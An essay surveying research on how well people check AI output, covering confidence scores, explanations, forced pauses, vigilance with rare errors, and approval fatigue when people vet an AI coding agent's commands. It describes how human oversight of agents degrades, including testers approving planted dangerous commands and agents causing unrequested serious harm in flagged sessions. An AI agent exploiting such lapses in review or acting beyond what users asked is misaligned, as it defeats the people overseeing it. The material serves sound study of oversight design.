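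Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. Sixteen programmers fixed only one of two silent errors, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person with themselves, since people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't check more than others. So asking yourself whether you were as careful as usual may be more useful than asking whether you're sure.

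Visible activity was also misleading. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised a silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They also went without typing for a larger share of the time when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably predict who would succeed.

More skilled programmers fixed more silent errors. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though these percentages are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents showed no such relationship. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging a model's answers about it. The two results are compatible because people can misjudge their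 own knowledge, and because skilled programmers can write and run tests, while Steyvers and colleagues' participants could only read the answers.

Feedback seemed to help too. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed the programmers how their solutions had done. The share of silent errors they fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, though practice may account for part of the gain. They recognised errors more often but didn't check more often. Their confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

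A visible failure may also have made programmers more attentive for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence at best.

The setting was artificial, with short exercises and planted errors, and at least one participant admitted trying less hard because nothing was at stake. But the programmers were warned that the tests were incomplete, and the tasks were small enough to read in full. People who review an agent's changes to a large program often have neither advantage.

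### When the AI is better at the task than its judge

The researchers knew the right answer in all these experiments, but that becomes harder to guarantee as AI improves. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and their answers, from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. The researchers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

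OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web access and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 right. Its score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong for differing from the specialists' solutions. When the specialists rechecked their work, they found subtle errors in those solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and also found broken evaluations.

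Faulty answer keys distort measures of reliance. A physicist who accepted one of Astra's disputed answers would have been wrongly counted as overrelying on Astra, and one who rejected the answer would have been wrongly credited with catching an error.

A judge can often find an error in an output without being able to solve the problem. This matters once the AI is clearly better at the task than the judge, because comparing the output with the judge's own answer is then no longer useful. In one case, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. Anyone who compared the solution closely with the question could have noticed. Two weaker models used formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem, a mistake the researchers thought would be obvious to an expert. Similarly, the programmers who tested a charge against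 an equal refund needed to know only one thing that a correct program must do. Such tests can prove that an output is wrong, but an incorrect output may still pass a few of them.

Kubsch suggests a different standard, in which calibration depends on how well people use the evidence they have. A reader who accepts a false claim is still calibrated if nothing they know gives them reason to doubt it. A specialist who rejected Astra's answer after a careful calculation of their own was also calibrated, though mistaken. This standard is fair to the person being judged because it doesn't blame them for errors they couldn't have spotted. It is less useful to someone who has to act on the answer, because a perfectly calibrated reader could repeatedly approve errors they had no way to detect. Lee and See's definition accounts for that danger by comparing trust with what the system can actually do,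 but applying it requires knowing how reliable the system is.

The specialists in Chandra and colleagues' study had good reason to believe both their own calculations and the AI's, so they rechecked the work when the two disagreed. A judge doesn't have to be better than the AI to do this, but does need to have attempted the problem separately. People usually don't recheck when the answers agree, so they can miss a mistake that both answers share. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so an answer key could in principle contain the same mistake as the AI's answer.

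## Whether explanations, confidence scores and forced pauses help

Designers have tried to make AI errors easier to catch mainly by showing the user how confident the AI is, adding an explanation of its answer, or making the user stop and think before accepting it. Researchers often judge these aids by whether they produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In the 100-case example, User B achieved this with the AI, but User A did not.

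The overlap between a person's errors and the AI's limits what any aid can achieve. In that example they shared 8 errors, so even a perfect judge could score only 92. If the person had also been wrong on all 20 questions the AI got wrong, a perfect judge could score at most 80, the same as the AI.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an AI's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. If the scores are accurate, users can accept the answers that are more likely to be right than their own and rely on themselves for the rest.

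Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores with 72 people, who guessed whether individuals in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants made their own guess, then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of 10 that the AI was right about similar people. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

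The confidence scores changed behaviour as intended. With them, participants turned to the AI much more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas without them they turned to it about equally often whatever its confidence. Yet their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because people and the AI tended to go wrong on the same cases. Profiles that left the AI unsure were also hard for the participants, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. When the AI was very confident, participants and the AI mostly agreed anyway. So participants who saw a low score had good reason to doubt the AI, but they had no better answer of their own.

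The AI's confidence was between 50% and 60% in a fifth of the cases. If it was right in 55% of those, someone who could get 70% right would add 3 points to the overall score by taking them over, while someone who got 50% right would lose a point. Zhang and colleagues tried to give people knowledge the AI lacked by hiding marital status from one version of it and telling half the participants about it. This made no significant difference, perhaps because that version was almost as accurate as the full one, at 83% against 84% on ordinary cases. The experiment therefore hardly tested what happens when a person knows something important that the AI doesn't.

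Andersson and Elmqvist cite this result as a sign that trust calibration isn't working well. It suggests that calibrated trust isn't enough to improve decisions. But the participants had little to add to the AI's judgement, and with only 36 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

A language model's answer can contain many claims, some much less reliable than others, so a single confidence score may not show which ones need checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared scores for the whole answer, for each step of its reasoning, and for individual words. The 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from answers that GPT-4o mini, an older model, had written in advance. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

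| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Red shading on doubtful words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

The d′ values are approximate, and the group differences in telling right answers from wrong ones could be due to chance. Final accuracy did not differ significantly either. Shading words had the clearest effect on agreement, raising it from 67.4% to 73.0% overall. People might assume that unshaded words are reliable, though the study didn't test this.

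More worryingly, participants who saw scores for each step opened fewer links and made fewer web searches than those who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge reliability without leaving the page. But these participants were replacing some outside checks with scores from the model itself, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

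The displays differed in more than how finely they showed uncertainty. The shading used the probabilities the model assigned to its words, while the other scores came from prompting the model to rate its own uncertainty. The displays also looked different, and any of these differences could have affected behaviour.

A designer can also warn people about an AI's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura and colleagues showed some participants in the skin-lesion study that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction. Of the five introductions they compared, only this one reliably affected calibration, and only in people's ratings of individual cases. Calibration did not steadily improve as people worked through the 15 cases.

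### Explanations

In many early experiments, explanations appeared to help because the AI was much more accurate than the people. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, people were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with AI help, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. Anything that leads people to follow such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them spot the AI's mistakes.

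Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to decide whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law-school admission questions. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was a set of highlighted words or phrases, and for law-school questions, it was a short argument written by an expert.

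For beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting the recommendation reached 88%. On all three tasks, explanations did not significantly improve on a confidence score alone. For beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining only the recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

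Book reviews were a partial exception, because highlights supporting the AI's recommendation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

They also tried showing the case for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with doubtful recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

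Andersson and Elmqvist use this experiment to argue that giving people more material to judge may worsen the problem. They leave out that every group judging AI advice, including those who saw only a recommendation and a confidence score, achieved complementary performance, meaning that on average they did better than either people or the AI alone. The researchers had deliberately matched people and the AI in accuracy, though, which made such a gain easier to achieve.

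In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) defend explanations by considering how much work they save. They argue that earlier experiments mostly used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the original task. For example, someone checking a written argument about a law-school question still has to read the question and think through its logic. On this view, overreliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and accept the AI's answer if checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

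Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that indicated which of four exits a maze led to. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that size takes much more effort than following a highlighted path. A written version of the same path, such as "left, up, right", did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. It contained the information needed to catch the mistake, but people had to trace the directions onto the maze themselves.

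People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, catching and correcting every error earns an average of 10 extra cents per maze at the higher rate. At the lower rate it earns a fifth of a cent, and few people would carefully trace a path through a huge maze for that.

Overreliance fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people saw this version. It also isn't realistic for most tasks, because software that can mark the exact point of an error has already found it and could withhold the answer instead. The highlighted path is a better model for practical use, since the person still has to find the error but can do so quickly.

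Fok and Weld, who both also co-authored Bansal and colleagues' study, turn this into a general theory in their 2023 paper *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning. They compare useful explanations to solutions of certain hard mathematical problems, which can take a very long time to find but are quick to check. One example is colouring a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match.

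An analysis of 29 tasks from earlier research sorted them by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tasks where they did, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone, which is called complementary performance. In the other 24, explanations were never clearly responsible for such a result. Pairs achieved it in three of those tasks, including both listed from Bansal and colleagues, but they also achieved it without explanations.

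Fok and Weld found this pattern by sorting the studies themselves after the results were known. They acknowledge that whether an explanation "allows verification" is a matter of degree, and knowing a study's outcome could have influenced how they classified it. The maze studies are stronger evidence because the researchers varied how much effort checking took and recorded what people did.

Fok and Weld are also pessimistic about most tasks that researchers have studied. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend, it can list the facts that most influenced its prediction, but nothing on the screen can show whether the prediction is right. Factual questions are more promising, because a quotation from a trusted source can show whether an answer is right. This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that links to sources helped slightly, though most participants never opened one. A quotation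 beside the answer would save readers from having to open a link, but they would still need to know that the quotation was genuine.

#### Reasoning traces

Many AI systems now display a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that the model produces before its final answer. The trace may not show how the model actually reached that answer, but it could still help a reader check the logic, just as a highlighted path can help someone check the answer to a maze whether or not the AI used that path.

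Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten reasoning problems in the style of the law-school admission test. The AI models in the study got five of the ten right. One group saw GPT-5's answers, another saw the same answers with a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw a full reasoning trace from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model.

| | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full trace |
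|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The summaries raised trust without improving performance. This comparison is the cleanest because both groups used GPT-5. The poor result for full traces is harder to interpret because that group used a different model and had to press a button to see the final answer. Either difference could have lowered the group's scores, even though the researchers had picked problems on which the two models did equally well.

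People in all three groups overestimated their scores by about two problems, and neither kind of trace made them better at recognising which of their answers were right. Fernandes and colleagues found that overestimation was linked to how pleasant people found the interface, rather than to how much they trusted the AI. A long argument about a logic problem also takes effort to check, so based on the maze studies, we would not expect these traces to help much. A trace that led the reader to one decisive fact might help more.

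### Forced pauses

Even a good explanation doesn't help someone who ignores it. Cognitive forcing adds steps that make people think before they see or accept AI advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to avoid hasty conclusions.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three ways of showing people an AI's suggestion. In the first, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for it. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The AI was simulated and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

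The researchers compared the three versions as a group with ordinary explanations, and found no significant differences among the three. These were the results for picking the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

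Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's errors than people who had no AI at all. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point improvement on those should have added almost 5 points overall. The actual difference was 1 point, which implies that accuracy on the other meals fell from roughly 72% to 67% because some people rejected good suggestions.

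People seem to become both better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (discrimination) and more willing to reject suggestions (criterion). If we treat a correct answer as acceptance when the AI was right, d′, a measure of discrimination, rises from about 0.2 to 0.5. These figures are rough because they come from adjusted group averages. The benefits and losses nearly cancelled out in this task, but they wouldn't if missing an error did far more harm than rejecting a good suggestion, as when judging a suspicious mole.

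The benefits also depended on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which psychologists call "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, 2% of people high in this trait got both the ingredient and the replacement right without forcing, and 11% did with it. For people low in the trait, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups got much better at the simpler step of picking the ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group.

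Buçinca and colleagues also found that people tended to give lower ratings for trust and preference when they did better on cases the AI got wrong. Andersson and Elmqvist take this as a sign that people resist the most effective designs. But the dislike was fairly mild. When people rated how much they wanted to use the system frequently on a five-point scale, they averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with ordinary explanations, and the difference was not statistically significant. They did find the forcing versions more complex.

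Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises a 373-person experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The paper also describes a study in which people who saw only part of an AI's solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw the complete solution relied on wrong answers least. Perhaps having a complete solution to check helped more than having to finish the reasoning.

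*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that forced pauses don't change enough, because the interface still explains only the machine's recommendation, even if that recommendation comes later. It proposes organising support around the hypotheses a person is considering. Bansal and colleagues tried something a little like this when they highlighted evidence for both a positive and a negative reading of a review, though people still saw which reading the AI recommended. Accuracy was no better than with a confidence score alone.

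Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. People who stop to think at a forced pause in the first ten cases may click through it automatically by the thousandth, and they may go back to accepting answers quickly once the pause is removed.

### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of this research, combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. On average, human-AI pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair falls at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results.

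Buçinca and colleagues note that people with AI help typically do better than people working alone but worse than the AI by itself. User A fits this pattern, scoring 60 alone and 76 with an AI that scores 80. That is a large improvement for someone who has to make the decision personally, but an organisation that could let the AI decide has reason to ask what the person adds.

The average also combines very different situations. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than the people alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can more easily recognise bad advice about it. People who are worse at it override good advice more often and have worse answers to replace it with.

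Andersson and Elmqvist rely on a contrast between losses on decision tasks and gains on creation tasks. That contrast was statistically significant, but only about 37 of the 370 effects came from creation tasks. A significant difference between the two types of task also doesn't prove that working with AI reliably helps with creation. And because experiments weren't randomly assigned to decision or creation tasks, other differences between them, such as how good the AI was, could explain part of the gap.

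The average also can't show how well a particular aid works, because it groups experiments with unhelpful word highlights together with those that showed an easily checked path. The human-AI pairs in Bansal and colleagues' study succeeded and those in Zhang and colleagues' study did not, although both had confidence scores. What each person could add to the AI's judgement probably mattered more than the scores.

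All the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate today's models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) attempts to keep the evidence current by using AI agents to find new studies, extract their results and update the averages with little human involvement. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This loss is larger than the one Vaccaro and colleagues found, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so it isn't clear evidence that the problem has grown.

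It is likely to grow, at least on tasks with a correct answer, because a better AI leaves fewer errors for a person to fix and more right answers that they might change to wrong ones. On the 50 physics problems that Chandra and colleagues collected, GPT-6 Astra made one error. A physicist who corrected it but wrongly rejected two right answers would lower the score from 49 to 48.

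## Why detection falls when errors are rare and checks repeat

A person who checks an AI that is right 99% of the time reads about 99 correct answers for every wrong one. Psychologists have studied work like this since the Second World War, mostly among radar operators, baggage screeners and radiologists. They have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and miss more the longer they watch. People also stop paying attention to a warning they have seen many times, and stop checking a machine that has always worked. These causes often act together, but they call for different remedies. This research is the best support for Andersson and Elmqvist's claim that vigilance scales poorly.

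### Rare errors

Suppose a checker questions 80% of an AI's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the checker flags 400 of those and 50 of the right ones, so 89% of the flags are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong, the checker flags 8 of them and 99 right ones, so about 7% of the flags are correct. The checker is equally good at telling right from wrong in both cases. But when errors are rare, most of the checker's doubts are false alarms, as with the alarm for a rare fault.

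A checker whose doubts prove groundless more than nine times in ten will reasonably start to need more doubt before stopping to check an output. How much more depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless check. The table shows the best a checker can do with 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, if their ability to tell right from wrong outputs stays the same (a d′ of 2.12) and only the criterion, the amount of doubt they need before stopping, changes.

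| Cost of missing an error | Errors caught, out of 100 | Right outputs questioned, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| About 62 times a needless check | 80 | 990 |
| 10 times a needless check | 49 | 160 |
| The same as a needless check | 14 | 6 |

The checker in the bottom row misses 86% of the errors, which is sensible given those costs. But this checker adds very little to what the AI does alone, and an employer who expects the checker to catch most errors will be disappointed.

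Checkers can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare and still let fewer through. If half of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a checker who misses 20% of the errors lets 1,000 through. If 1% are wrong, a checker who misses 86% of them lets 86 through.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

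Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, by 1.80 standard deviations on average, but had no reliable effect on how well they could tell whether something was there. The researchers found no clear difference between novices and professionals. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

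The shift was also larger when people learned after each picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues think this is because people learn how rare targets are when they are repeatedly told that nothing was there. Someone checking an AI seldom gets feedback that quickly, so many of these experiments may overstate the effect. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even shift the other way and begin counting doubtful cases as examples of the rare category. A reviewer who hasn't found a mistake for hours might start objecting to harmless wording.

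The best evidence from a real workplace comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They slipped 100 mammograms with known outcomes, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the ordinary workload.

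Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how rare cancer was. The false-positive rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If the radiologists had changed only their criterion, the clinic rate should have been about 10%, so their discrimination may also have been worse there, though 100 cases are too few to be sure.

People also adjust to how often they see each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So someone who often catches an AI inventing citations may stay alert for that error but overlook a kind they have rarely seen.

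Some misses happen because people answer too fast. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among other objects in 1,400 pictures. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 31% of the tools. A second group, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed 10%. In the misses they corrected, they had noticed the tool but had already pressed the wrong key. Answers took less than three seconds on average, so these errors probably matter little to someone who spends ten minutes on a report. They could matter a lot to someone approving a stream of short requests, especially if an approved action can't be undone.

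Other remedies have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only mixing in bursts of searches where targets were common, with feedback, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. An employer could do something similar by planting known errors among an AI's outputs. This would make reviewers more suspicious, which is worthwhile if missed errors do serious harm, but wouldn't necessarily make them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

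Many experiments on reliance have used an AI that was wrong a quarter or half of the time, far more often than today's leading models are on everyday tasks, so participants had many chances to learn that it made mistakes. If findings from visual search carry over to checking AI output, people would miss a larger share of errors when an AI is wrong only once in a hundred answers. The comparison is imperfect because a baggage screener knows what a gun looks like, whereas an AI's error can take almost any form, and recognising it may depend more on knowledge than on careful looking.

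### Time on task

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed signals. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a clock-like display for two hours and report whenever the pointer took a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that it can appear within five minutes in demanding tasks.

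Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025) that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), Robison, Flores and Rudd also found that feedback helps, though its benefit depends on a person's cognitive ability.

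Researchers have argued for more than 60 years about what declines. In 1963, they offered three explanations. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people become more reluctant to report a signal, which is a change in criterion. Mackworth and Taylor concluded that people become worse at telling signals from everything else, which is a loss of discrimination. Jerison and Pickett suggested that people stop attending for part of the time. Klein and Feltmate point out that this last explanation is hard to distinguish from the other two. Someone who isn't looking reports nothing, so correct reports and false alarms fall together, and the results look like a stricter criterion combined with poorer discrimination.

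The disagreement affects whether employers can improve the checking of AI output by rewarding reviewers for raising doubts. The reward could work if reviewers have merely become reluctant to object, but if they have stopped reading, it won't help unless it also gets them to read.

More recent theories differ on why attention fails. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude in *Advances in vigilance research*, their introduction to a collection of new studies, that no single theory accounts for the decline. Proposed causes include depletion of a limited mental resource, weakening control over attention, and people continually weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about. In two of the studies, performance declined less when people were more motivated or interested, so depletion can't be the whole explanation. This is compatible with Mackworth's finding about urging,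 because telling someone to concentrate doesn't make a dull task more interesting.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical screening image stays visible until the reader moves on. AI output usually stays visible too. A reviewer whose mind wanders halfway through a contract can reread it, but only if they notice the lapse.

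Mind wandering may also explain much of the increase in misses when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the search. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group.

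If this is right, the sensible adjustment in the table above only partly explains why real checkers miss errors, and breaks or more engaging work could help them catch some of those errors. However, the experiment relied on people's own reports of mind wandering and gave no feedback, and criterion shifts tend to be smaller without feedback. Mind wandering also can't explain all of the results, because it made people slower to answer that no target was there, while rarity made them faster.

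### Habituation and complacency

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. In 2015, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with each repetition. It fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing. A person can therefore habituate to a warning within minutes, long before they are tired, and still react normally to a new one.

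Complacency is failing to check a machine adequately because it has seemed dependable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it in 1993 with a flight simulation. People steered and managed fuel while an automatic system watched for faults, and were supposed to notice any fault it missed. They were much worse at this when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. The sessions were equally long, so time on task doesn't explain the difference. When watching for faults was their only job, people did it well whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that people may supervise AI poorly, because they often give it work so that they can do something else.

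Calibrated trust requires people to check a reliable machine less often. This becomes complacency when they check less than they should, given the machine's record and the possible harm. If an assistant has handled a thousand routine emails well, people can reasonably check its routine emails less closely, but that record is little evidence of whether it can safely delete a customer database.

Language models may encourage complacency in a new way. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth argues that a model that hedges and explains itself can seem to have an inner supervisor watching for its mistakes, so the person in charge may relax too much. Hallsworth offers no experiment on this, but it would fit Villavicencio and colleagues' finding that people made fewer outside checks when they saw confidence scores for each step.

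Software that marks possible tumours on medical scans creates a similar risk. Earlier studies cited in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* linked poor results to over-reliance on the marks. The effects were stronger when the marks were present from the start than when they appeared after a first decision. An AI that highlights its own doubtful sentences might likewise do less harm if it showed the highlights after the reader had read the text once.

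### Approving an AI agent's commands

The largest recent test of repeated checking comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's undated post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* said that users accepted 93% of these requests and described an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

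Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve commands without reading them. The figure alone can't establish that, because most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reviewer would have approved those too. The contrast with plans shows that users are willing to say no. But people can reject a plan just because they want something different, and it makes more sense to object to a plan than to the fortieth small command needed to carry it out.

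Users' settings are stronger evidence that the permission requests wear them down. As of June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing permission that allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

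Anthropic published these results to justify its plan to make an automated check the default for many users. The same post reports that this check blocked 89% of the planted commands. The testers were also paid to finish an exercise on code that wasn't their own, so they had less reason to read a command than someone who could lose a week of work or their company's customer records.

The decline over the session is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who saw it after more than 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also doesn't say how often testers rejected harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether the late group had become worse at recognising danger or just less willing to reject anything.

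If the decline is real, any of the causes described so far could explain it. A tester who has approved 50 harmless requests has learned that dangerous ones are rare, has been working for a while, and has seen nearly the same box 50 times. Further experiments could separate these causes. A break should restore detection if time on task is the problem. Changing the look of the request should help if testers have stopped paying attention to it, and planting dangerous commands more often should help if they have stopped expecting any.

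But even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. Fatigue that builds up over an hour can't explain that, so a better-rested reviewer might do little better. Perhaps the testers brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, didn't understand the commands, or saw no reason to care about a test environment.

Anthropic's evidence from real use also favors the automated check over manual approval, but it is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm done in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users mostly chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

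These findings don't show that careful human review is worse than the automated check. In Anthropic's undated post, the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions, and the company said that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its case for automation depends on how people actually respond to dozens of requests a day. The tester study has flaws, but its evidence on this is hard to dismiss because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the automated check.

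### Errors that are both rare and irregular

A reviewer could cope with rare errors by saving attention for the cases where they are most likely. This is harder with language models, because their failures are less predictable than those of people or many machines. Many machines fail under known conditions, and a person who can solve a hard equation can normally add two small numbers.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8%. Given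 several attempts, they succeeded on every family of variants, so lack of ability doesn't explain the drop. A user who sees a model succeed at a task therefore can't assume that it will succeed at a nearly identical one the next day.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the models probably err less often on ordinary easy questions. That would make it harder for people to stay alert for errors.

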